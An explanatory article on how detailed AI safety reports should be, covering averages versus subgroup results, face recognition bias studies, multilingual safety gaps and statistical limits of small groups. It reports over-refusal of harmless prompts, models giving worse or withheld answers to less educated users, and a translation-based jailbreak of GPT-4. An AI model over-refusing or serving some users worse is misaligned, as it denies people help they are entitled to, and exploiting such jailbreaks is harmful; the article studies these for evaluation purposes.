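# How Detailed Should Mandatory AI Safety Reports Be? Averages, Subgroups and What Regulators Require

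## What a safety report contains and how finely it can be divided

An AI safety report describes how an organisation tested an AI model and what the tests found. It can cover dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and more ordinary failures, such as giving a distressed user bad advice or turning down good job applicants. Some reports are voluntary and others are required by law. They range from a page or two to more than two hundred pages, but length is a poor indicator of how much information they contain about any particular group of people.

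The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", builds a model or system and puts it on the market. The deployer uses the system in its own work, as an employer does when it screens applicants. Either may write a report, and so may an outside auditor who tests the system. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while the deployer knows which people the system is used on. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, therefore wanted more information from both about the system, including its training data, and about its use, including incidents and outputs.

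Outside checks of AI test results are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs (a benchmark is a standard set of test questions), only one party had reported a result.

Safety reports take several forms. A model card briefly summarizes one model, including its purpose and test results. A system card describes a model together with the safeguards around it, and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish one when they release a major new model. A technical file is the documentation that EU law requires from providers of high-risk AI systems. A bias audit compares how a tool treats different groups, for instance whether a hiring tool passes men more often than women.

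### Where results by group came from

Model cards made results by group a standard part of AI documentation. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record in nine sections, from basic details to caveats. Results would be listed separately for each factor that might change how well the model works: the group a person belongs to, the instrument that captures the input (such as a camera), and the environment (such as poor light).

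They also asked for results on combinations of factors, because of a failed lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid and others brought against General Motors in 1976. The judges concluded that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white, and the Black factory workers were men. Separate figures for women and for Black people therefore did not show how the company treated Black women, who are an intersectional group, meaning one defined by two traits at once.

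Reporting results by subgroup is older in medicine. Mitchell and colleagues noted that in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trial results broken down by age, race and gender.

Many AI developers say they follow the model card template of Mitchell and colleagues, but NTIA found that their documents varied greatly in breadth and depth. Meta's card for its LLaMA model gave the share of training data from each source, including 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. Its card for Llama 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data.

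### Ways to divide a result

An aggregate result is one figure for all test cases or all people. A disaggregated result gives the same measure separately for each group, language, setting or kind of harm. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a test of 100 cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong has an aggregate accuracy of 90%, but its disaggregated accuracy is 100% for A and 0% for B.

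Even a single overall figure requires choosing how to average. *Rigor in AI* (2025) describes three ways to average people's ratings of a model, which give equal weight to every rating, every user or every item rated. Suppose one user leaves 80 good ratings and 20 others leave one bad rating each. The feedback is 80% good if every rating has equal weight but less than 5% good if every user does, and both are correct averages of the same data.

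A developer can divide results in at least six ways. The most familiar is by kind of harm, with one figure for self-harm, another for fraud and so on. Another is by affected group. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) combines the two by reporting scores for users under 18 in six categories, including eating disorders, emotional reliance and access to age-restricted goods. The affected group in OpenAI's test is the people using the chatbot, but in a test for prejudice it is usually the people the chatbot is talking about, who may never use it.

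Results can also differ by language or dialect, by the product a model is built into, by the hardware it runs on and by the place where it is used. Barocas and colleagues cite a comparison of six systems that recognise objects in photographs, all of which were substantially less accurate on household objects from lower-income countries.

Model version matters because a developer may fix or introduce a fault between releases. Mitchell and colleagues compared two versions of a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated the different terms more evenly.

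The finest way to divide test results is by individual test item. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for storing results. A summary file holds the totals, and an optional companion file holds each prompt, the model's output, the reference answer and the score. For AI agents, which act through software tools, the companion file can include every tool call. Anyone with this file can regroup the results in ways the original tester never thought of, provided the items carry the right labels. For example, comparing results across dialects requires a record of each prompt's dialect.

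The summary file also records the test settings, because a score can depend on how the test is run. The model LLaMA 65B had published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same benchmark, and the difference came from the testing software.

A headline figure may already cover less than it appears to. Reuel and colleagues traced the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. They found that the figure is one testing firm's result for accuracy on the advanced portion of MATH-500, a variant of the benchmark.

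### One chatbot, fine and coarse at once

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its chatbot model Claude Fable 5.1 is detailed in some respects and not in others. One of its tests measures how often the model avoids helping with a clearly harmful request. Anthropic ran this test in 16 policy areas and seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean.

| Way of dividing | What the card gives for single harmful requests |
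|---|---|
| Model version | Separate rates for Fable 5.1 and four other Claude models |
| Setting of use | Separate rates for the bare model and for the claude.ai product |
| Kind of harm | One overall rate, plus separate tables for areas such as child safety, self-harm and disordered eating |
| Language | One rate for all seven languages together |
| Single items | A described example, with no full record |

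The results differ by setting. The bare model, which other businesses build into their own products, gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, compared with 99.53% on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing instructions. The gap was much wider in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. The bare model behaved appropriately throughout 60% of these conversations (±14 points), compared with 94% (±7 points) on claude.ai. A company building a counselling service on the bare model would need to know the lower figure.

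The card is less useful to a Hindi speaker because the pooled rate does not show whether the model is as careful in Hindi as in English. Anthropic ran the test in both languages and could presumably compare the results.

The card also gives only overall scores for bias. Anthropic tested the model with a standard set of questions covering age, race, gender, disability and socioeconomic status. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful, without giving enough information to tell. The model's bias score was 0.03% on ambiguous questions like this and −0.91% on questions that supplied the answer, where zero means no lean towards or away from stereotypes. Each score combines all the attributes, so a reader cannot tell whether the model is more biased about age than about race.

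Separate scores for age and gender would not show how a model treats older women. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on how well models match the views of human populations, states the general rule that success at one level of detail does not imply success at another.

### Accuracy for a group and harm to a group

A system can be accurate for a group and still harm it, partly because different errors hurt different people. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition lock on an office door. If it fails to recognise an employee, that person cannot get to work and may feel singled out. If it wrongly admits a stranger, the employer may lose property. A single accuracy figure for each group combines the two errors. They add that unequal performance is only one kind of unfairness, since a system can also produce output that stereotypes or demeans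 people. They also note that some people may see face recognition as a threat even when it works well.

For chatbots, the corresponding errors are harmful answers and needless refusals. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both in 21 open-weight models. They define the harmful compliance rate as the probability that a model produces an unsafe output when given a toxic prompt, and the over-refusal rate as the probability that it refuses a harmless one. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across the models (r = −0.03), so neither can substitute for the other.

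Llama-3.1-8B produced unsafe output for only 0.19% of toxic prompts about Jewish people, but it also refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned them. A report limited to harmful answers would make the model look close to perfect for this group because it would leave out these refusals.

### The choices behind any result by group

A rule that requires developers to "report by group" leaves many choices open. Barocas and colleagues sort them into questions of why, who, when, what, where and how.

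The first question is why to run the test, because the purpose sets the standard of proof. A confirmatory evaluation states a hypothesis in advance and accounts for every other possible cause of a gap between groups. An exploratory evaluation looks for gaps that merit further study. Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known evaluations as exploratory. Exploratory evidence is enough to prompt an investigation, but probably not enough to justify a penalty.

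"Who" covers both the testers and the people in the test. A developer's own team understands the system's parts and can test before release. Outsiders tend to be more credible, but they usually see only inputs and outputs, and often only once the product is on sale, so who tests largely determines when. The tester also has to choose whether to group people by social categories such as race or by visible properties such as skin tone. Race matters more in people's lives, but a tester has to ask for it or guess it, and guessing is unreliable and ethically doubtful.

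A test can cover a whole system or one component. Software that identifies faces depends on other software to detect them first, so a test that uses only photographs in which detection succeeded will miss everyone the detector overlooked. The test's location matters for a similar reason, because a laboratory test of the office lock leaves out the lighting at the door and the guard who can overrule the machine.

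"How" covers the data, the measure, the statistics and the amount to disclose. For example, testing face detection only in good light hides a performance gap that appears in poor light for people with darker skin. Al Hasan and Biswas corrected for a similar imbalance in their data. Some groups appeared more often in toxic prompts, which models refuse more often anyway, and the correction changed some refusal rates by up to 2.16 percentage points.

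Developers can also present the same result in different ways. If a system fails to recognise 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, a developer can truthfully report either a gap of nine percentage points or a tenfold difference. Two developers could therefore both follow a rule to report by group and still publish figures that readers can't compare.

### Five separate duties

Debates about detailed reporting often treat five separate duties as one. The duty to measure means testing in a way that produces a result for each group. Developers can do this without publishing the results, and according to Barocas and colleagues, teams that evaluate their own systems by group often disclose no details. The duty to keep a record means storing the results, ideally item by item, so that someone can check or regroup them later.

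Telling a regulator or a customer the results is a further step, and it can happen in confidence. NTIA suggested that sensitive information might go only to groups trusted to protect it, including government. Publishing the results makes them available to everyone, which carries some risk. Barocas and colleagues warn that others can use a public test dataset to build systems that harm the groups it was meant to help.

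The last duty is to meet a threshold, where a result on the wrong side has consequences. OpenAI's own safety policy, for example, required safeguards even for use inside the company when OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. This threshold concerns what the model as a whole can do, not how well it serves any group.

A law can set a different level of detail for each duty. It could require a developer to measure results by dialect and keep every test item on file for the regulator, but let the developer publish a single average. It could also require developers to publish results by race and sex but attach no consequence to a bad figure. The question is how finely the law should make developers divide their safety results for each duty.

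## How an average can hide a failing subgroup

An overall failure rate is the average of each group's failure rate, weighted by the group's share of the cases. Large groups count the most, so a small group can have a very high failure rate without changing the average much.

Suppose a chatbot has two groups of users, one with 95% of them and the other with 5%. In the larger group, 1.5% of people receive a harmful answer, and in the smaller group, 11.5% do. The overall rate is 0.95 × 1.5% + 0.05 × 11.5% = 2.0%. The developer then releases a new version, and the rate falls to 1.0% in the larger group but rises to 15% in the smaller one. The overall rate still falls, to 1.7%.

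The new version lowers the total number of people who receive a harmful answer from 20,000 to 17,000, but raises the number in the smaller group from 5,750 to 7,500. A report with only the overall rate would present the new version as an improvement and leave out the increase in the smaller group.

Readers who know the average failure rate and a group's share of users can calculate the highest failure rate the group could have. If the overall rate is r and the group's share is w, that limit is r/w, capped at 100%, and it is reached when every failure falls on the group. Here the limit is 2.0% divided by 5%, or 40%, so the smaller group's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. With the same 2% average, every member of a group that made up 2% of users or less could be getting a harmful answer. The new version lowers the limit from 40% to 34% even though the group's real rate goes up.

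The share in this formula is the group's share of the test, which can be very different from its share of users. If 5% of users write in Igbo but the test contains no Igbo prompts, the average doesn't measure how the model performs for them.

### When the mix of cases changes

In the example above, the two groups kept the same shares. If the shares change, the average can improve while every group's results get worse. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

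Suppose a developer tests a model on equal numbers of English and Hindi prompts. The model gives harmful answers to 1% of the English prompts and 8% of the Hindi ones, or 4.5% overall. The developer then tests the next version on a set that is 90% English. This version gives harmful answers to 2% of the English prompts and 10% of the Hindi ones, so it is worse in both languages, but its overall rate is 2.8%. The overall rate cannot fall while both languages get worse if the two tests use the same mix of languages. A developer that reports averages to compare versions should keep the mix constant, or at least state it.

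### Face analysis and face recognition

The best-known real example involves software that labels a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. The politicians came from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist supplied the final skin-type labels. These are the error rates:

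| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Dividing the results by skin type alone would have hidden a large gap between darker-skinned men and women. The error rate of Face++ for all darker-skinned people was 16.5%, which is much higher than the rate for the men and much lower than the rate for the women.

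The overall figures also depend heavily on who is in the test. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the parliamentarians but only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government test set from 2015. If the test had used IJB-A's mix of faces, IBM's overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%, even with the same error rate for each group.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had good resolution, consistent lighting and a wide range of skin types. On these, Microsoft's product made no mistakes with men or with lighter-skinned women, of whom there were only about 27, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. They concluded that image quality did not fully account for the gap. They were less sure that skin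 colour itself was the cause, because the training data might also have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender.

Face recognition is a different task, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a study of nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. NIST found that the rate of false positives, where the software matches two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of one person, often varied by a factor of less than 3.

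False positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans, although some algorithms developed in China reversed this pattern. Among algorithms developed in the United States, NIST found the highest false positive rates for American Indians. They are a small share of the US population, so their results would barely affect an average across the whole population.

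NIST now publishes the best and worst group for each algorithm on its *FRTE Demographics* page, which covers five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. To compare false positives, NIST adjusts every algorithm to the same overall rate, so buyers can distinguish products on that measure only by their results for each group.

The differences have persisted despite large gains in accuracy. In *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, analysed NIST's results. The top algorithm as of March 2025 produced 358 times as many false positives for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The rates were roughly one in 50 comparisons and one in 15,000. Averaged over the ten best algorithms, the rate for all West Africans was about 23 times the rate for Eastern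 Europeans.

These ratios may exaggerate the gap in ordinary use. FAS notes that cameras, lighting and labelling mistakes can differ between countries, and that small groups give noisy estimates. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told FAS that the company sees a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups in practice. NIST's photographs resemble passport and border images, so its results can't establish whether the factor for blurry security camera pictures is closer to 1.5 or 23. FAS counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps remained in that September's results.

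### One police system, three different pictures

A British test shows how much a report's findings depend on which error it counts. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, examined the software police use to search for faces in the Police National Database. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images, mostly police custody photographs.

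When the person in the photograph was in the database, the software ranked the correct image first in 99.91% of searches. A report with only this figure would suggest that the software works almost perfectly for everyone.

The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and the operator can set a threshold that the score must reach. When the person was not in the database, the correct result was no match, but at a threshold of 0.8, 2.7% of these searches returned somebody else. The rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black people combined 0.4% for men with 9.9% for women.

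At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches but missed more true ones. It found 98% of Asian people who were in the database, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people. A report on the same software could therefore show a gap in false matches, a gap in missed matches, or no visible gap, depending on the threshold and the figure reported.

The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) shows that even a regulator can lack such results. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the UK data protection regulator, said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The software was also an old version, and its maker said that later upgrades had significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK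 facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on a planned replacement, made by Idemia, reported that some settings combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups.

### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

Researchers in these tests knew which groups to compare, but medical AI often fails on groups that nobody has recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) calls this problem hidden stratification. A set of medical scans might use one label for a disease that takes several forms, some rarer or harder to see. A model can then score well on the disease overall and still miss its most dangerous form. The paper found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

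It also describes three ways to find such subsets. Experts can add finer labels to the data, which the paper calls schema completion, or look for patterns in the cases the model got wrong, which it calls error auditing. Software can also sort similar images into clusters so that researchers can check the results for each one.

According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), clustering can miss a failing subgroup because the usual methods sort images by the model's own internal representation of them. Training teaches a model to ignore details that seem irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as small differences in how a machine took the picture. If one of those details causes the failures, the representation may contain little trace of it. Dividing results by recorded traits such as age or sex would not reveal the problem either,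 because clinical records do not mention these details.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that models can fail on a subset of cases because they have learned shortcuts, such as relying on marks that one hospital's equipment leaves on its images. A hospital with different equipment would need to know this before buying the model, and a table of results by age, sex and race would not help. Item-level results would be more useful, because investigators cannot audit errors without a record of which cases the model got wrong. They would also need the images.

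### Language models and the people who use them

Much of the evidence on chatbots concerns the language of the prompt. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach that translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, which have relatively little text available for training models. Translation raised the rate of harmful responses from under 1% to 79%. Another review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), identifies the model as GPT-4 and notes that models also follow instructions less reliably in such languages.

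Those attempts were deliberate attacks, but ordinary users can run into the same weakness. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also cites a 2024 finding that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to produce harmful content, even when the user had no hostile intent.

The gap appears to have narrowed since then. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found mostly low rates of harmful responses and no significant effect of language within any single model.

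Other recent tests still find differences between languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the same 75 prompts in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English. In the other languages, 35 of its 375 responses (9.3%) were unsafe, with rates from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. If 95% of the prompts had been in English and 5% spread over the other languages, the model's average rate of unsafe responses would have been below 0.5%.

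Results were even less consistent across a larger set of languages. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages, which together have more than 1.2 billion speakers. Only 12.8% of prompts led to the same safety judgment across languages, and the share of safe responses varied by more than 17%. Some models refused harmless prompts too often in low-resource scripts, while others produced unsafe output.

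Models can also treat people differently within one language. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that every model it tested did worse for users with less formal education or weaker English, and worst for users with both. Anthropic's Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. These models are now old, but the finding matters for how to divide a report, because results by language would not show this gap if everyone writes in English.

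### Questions that fail every time

An average can also hide a model's failures on individual questions, no matter who asks them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The prompts formed 136 families of four close variants of one task, and every model attempted each prompt six times.

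The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16. By this standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

Some drop is inevitable, since 16 successes are harder to achieve than one, but its size shows how a model's failures are spread across prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the OpenAI model that came first, had a single-try accuracy of 97.8%. If its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). The actual figure was 92.4%. Extra tries also barely helped, since the probability of at least one correct answer in four tries at a prompt was 97.9%.

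Together, these figures mean that GPT-6.2 Astra answered most prompts correctly every time and failed about 2% of them almost every time. Someone who asks one of those questions will probably get another wrong answer by asking again, and the 97.8% average doesn't show this. Other models were less consistent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed and half from prompts where its answers varied.

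Different models often failed on the same prompt. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on one variant. Together, the 18 models failed 78 of 108 attempts at that variant, compared with 11 of 324 attempts at the other three. A developer who tested only one of the other three would probably have concluded that models could do the task.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately built the test from prompts that at least one model had failed, so its failure rates are higher than in everyday use. The test doesn't measure safety, but if a safety test produced the same pattern, a 98% rate of safe answers could mean that two prompts in every hundred drew a harmful answer nearly every time. A developer can tell whether failures are concentrated in a few prompts only by repeating each prompt and keeping the results for each one.

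### Harder cases or a worse system?

A gap between groups does not prove that a system treats one of them worse, because the groups may have different kinds of cases. Older patients, for example, may be harder to diagnose with any tool if they more often have several illnesses at once. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that performs as well as possible for every group will usually perform unequally, because the data differ from group to group. On this view, if a regulator demanded equal figures, developers might be unable to comply without making the model worse for somebody.

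The best way to test this explanation is to keep the cases the same and change only the group, which is possible with languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave eight models matched harmful and harmless requests in several languages and recorded how often the models complied by calling a software tool.

| Language | Tool calls for harmful requests | Tool calls for harmless requests | Difference (percentage points) |
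|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.7% | 97.2% | 35.5 |
| Chinese | 68.1% | 96.0% | 28.0 |
| Hindi | 83.1% | 96.2% | 13.1 |
| Igbo | 92.2% | 93.7% | 1.4 |

The models called tools slightly less often for harmless Igbo requests than for harmless English ones, so a general tendency to call tools more often in Igbo can't explain the result. In Igbo, the models could barely tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model can still refuse after calling a tool, so the table measures a weaker first line of defence rather than harmful answers.

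The gap also depended on the kind of harm. In the study's four lower-resource languages, the tool-call rate was 51.2 percentage points above the English rate for harassment and bullying, but only 10.3 points above it for copyright, where the English rate was already 88.2%. One figure per language would therefore hide most of the problem with harassment.

Even with matched prompts, a poor translation can change the request, and the grading software may be less accurate in some languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* checked its translations by keeping only prompts on which two translators broadly agreed, and no language's rate changed by more than 2.4 points. It did not check the grading software, so grading mistakes might account for part of the gap between 0% and 9.3%. Native speakers could check for such mistakes by grading a sample of answers in each language.

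For other groups, exact matching is impossible, because the same face can't be tested as both a man's and a woman's. Researchers can instead check whether the cases are hard for anyone else. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each of 315 candidate questions. People did best on visual questions, with 84% correct, and worst on mathematical and algorithmic ones, with 76%. The models did the opposite, scoring 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions and 83% on visual ones. People and models did not answer identical sets of questions, so only the order is comparable, but it shows that the models don't score lower on visual questions because those questions are harder in general.

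Another option is to recalculate the results for a different mix of cases. The National Physical Laboratory did this for searches for people who were not in the database, using a threshold of 0.7. When the search photographs were evenly balanced by ethnicity and sex, Black women made up 37% of the people whom the software wrongly ranked first. When the laboratory reweighted the photographs to match police arrest figures, their share fell to 9%, while the share of White men rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of photographs could matter more than bias in the algorithm. However, the share of Black women fell because they made up fewer of the searches, and the algorithm was no better at telling them apart.

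A matched comparison and a raw rate measure different things, and a regulator may need both. Suppose Hindi speakers get harmful answers from a chatbot more often than other users, only because they ask more medical questions. A test with the same questions in each language would show no gap, so the developer would know to improve the chatbot's medical answers rather than its Hindi. Until it did, Hindi speakers would still get harmful answers more often, and only the raw rate would show the difference.

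## How small groups limit what a report can show

A separate result for every group would expose failures that an average hides, but each result would rest on fewer test cases. With very few cases, chance affects the result more than the system's behaviour does.

### How many cases one result needs

Suppose a model's true rate of harmful answers is 2%. A test is unlikely to find exactly 2%, because some samples contain more failures than others by chance. The standard error measures how far a test result typically falls from the true rate. For a rate p and n test cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to judge results for small groups.

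The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 standard errors either way. To measure a 2% rate with a margin of one percentage point, a developer therefore needs 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01², or about 750 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

Comparing two groups takes more cases because both results are uncertain. Suppose the true rates are 2% and 4%, and the developer accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. It would need about 1,140 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 750 in each, it would miss the difference almost four times in ten.

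A model can pass every case in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would pass all 300 cases in a 300-case test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so a clean result on 300 cases only rules out rates above about 1%.

| Cases tested, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
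| 300 | 1% |
| 750 | 0.4% |

A report that covers five kinds of harm, eight groups of people and ten languages has 400 cells. At 750 cases per cell, it needs 300,000 graded cases. If the developer can grade only 10,000, each cell gets 25, and even a cell with no failures is consistent with a failure rate of 11%.

Some published tests are small. Anthropic's 60% figure for the bare Claude Fable 5.1 model in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had a margin of ±14 points. At 95% confidence, that would correspond to about 50 conversations. Splitting them across seven languages would leave about seven per language, with a margin of roughly ±36 points for each.

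The total number of cases in a group can also overstate the evidence behind an error rate. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, counts only the cases in which a given error is possible. If a group has 1,000 posts and 50 of them are harmful, the rate at which the system misses harmful posts is based on 50 cases.

Several cases from one person provide less evidence than the same number from different people. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, analysed speech recognition errors in 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated each speaker as one case, the confidence intervals became much wider, and the data no longer supported a separate effect for combinations of race and gender.

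Tests of language models have the same problem if they repeat prompts. If a model is as consistent as GPT-6.2 Astra was on *Humanity's First Exam*, the 750 results from running 75 prompts ten times each give about as much information about other prompts as running each prompt once.

### False alarms

The more groups a report covers, the more gaps appear by chance. Suppose a model performs equally well for all 400 groups in a report, and the developer compares each group's rate with the overall rate at the 5% significance level. About 20 groups will still show a statistically significant difference. A critic could present the largest of these gaps as proof of bias, and a developer whose model has a real gap could dismiss it as chance.

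To limit false alarms across many comparisons, statisticians demand stronger evidence for each gap. They usually measure the evidence with a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if there is no real difference. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 400 comparisons a p-value has to be below 0.000125. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, and *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used it for that reason. But the correction also misses more real gaps. At the stricter threshold, telling a 2% rate from a 4% rate takes about 3,170 cases per group instead of 1,140.

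*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* used the Holm-Bonferroni method, which gives the same protection but misses slightly fewer gaps. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags, rather than the chance of having any. As *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes it, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than k/m × 5%, where k is its position in the list and m is the number of groups. The auditor then flags the group with that p-value and every group before it.

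Suppose ten groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018 and six values above 0.1. Bonferroni and Holm-Bonferroni flag only the first group. Benjamini-Hochberg flags the first four, because 0.018 is below the threshold for the fourth-smallest value, 4/10 × 5%, or 0.02. Benjamini-Hochberg suits an internal search for problems, where a false alarm only means running another test. The stricter methods suit findings that could lead to a penalty.

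Software that searches for groups on which a model performs poorly needs similar safeguards. In simulations, *FairTree* (2026) found that one setting of SliceLine, a rival search tool, detected real differences but also produced far too many false positives.

Readers can't correct for multiple comparisons unless they know how many a developer made. If a developer checks 400 subgroup results for gaps and publishes only three, nobody else can tell whether those three gaps are more than chance would produce.

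### Fair on each trait, unfair in combination

Reporting one trait at a time keeps the number of comparisons low but, as in the General Motors case, can hide unfairness to people who combine traits. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem fairness gerrymandering. They imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a system that approves only Black men and white women. These are its approval rates:

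| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A report by sex would show equal rates, and so would a report by race, although the system never approves a Black woman.

Even when no one intends it, a model that seems fair on each trait separately can be unfair to subgroups that combine traits. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) trained models on four datasets to have similar false positive rates across the groups defined by each trait. On three of the datasets, these models were much less fair to finer subgroups than models trained to be fair to those subgroups. On the fourth, which concerned law students passing the bar exam, training for fairness on single traits was nearly enough to make the models fair to the subgroups too.

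Checking every combination of traits is difficult. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups from three traits with two values each, one trait with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, without including age. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary machine learning methods worked on their real data.

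Kearns and colleagues avoid drawing conclusions from tiny groups by multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population. A gap of 26 percentage points for a group that is 10% of the population scores 0.026. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups, which may include the people most in need of protection. If the limit is 0.01, a system could be wrong about every member of a group smaller than 1% of the population and still pass.

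The weighting can also discourage developers from collecting more data on small groups. If a group has a gap of 70 points, increasing its share of the data from 1% to 20% raises the score from 0.007 to 0.14, even though the system hasn't changed.

### Groups too small to prove anything

Some groups are so small that no result could prove discrimination. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if software rejects 90% of all job applicants, a group needs at least 35 applicants, all of them rejected, before the gap is statistically significant. Even a fair system with the same rejection rate would reject everyone in a group of 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Groups get even smaller when some applicants don't state their race or sex.

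A fixed cut-off, such as flagging every gap above ten percentage points, does not account for group size. When Ferrara and colleagues applied this rule to data on criminal defendants and incomes, it flagged small groups whose gaps could be due to chance and missed a smaller but statistically clear gap in a large group. Their method uses an ordinary significance test when there are at least 30 people with each outcome, both inside and outside the group. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which starts with a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the data.

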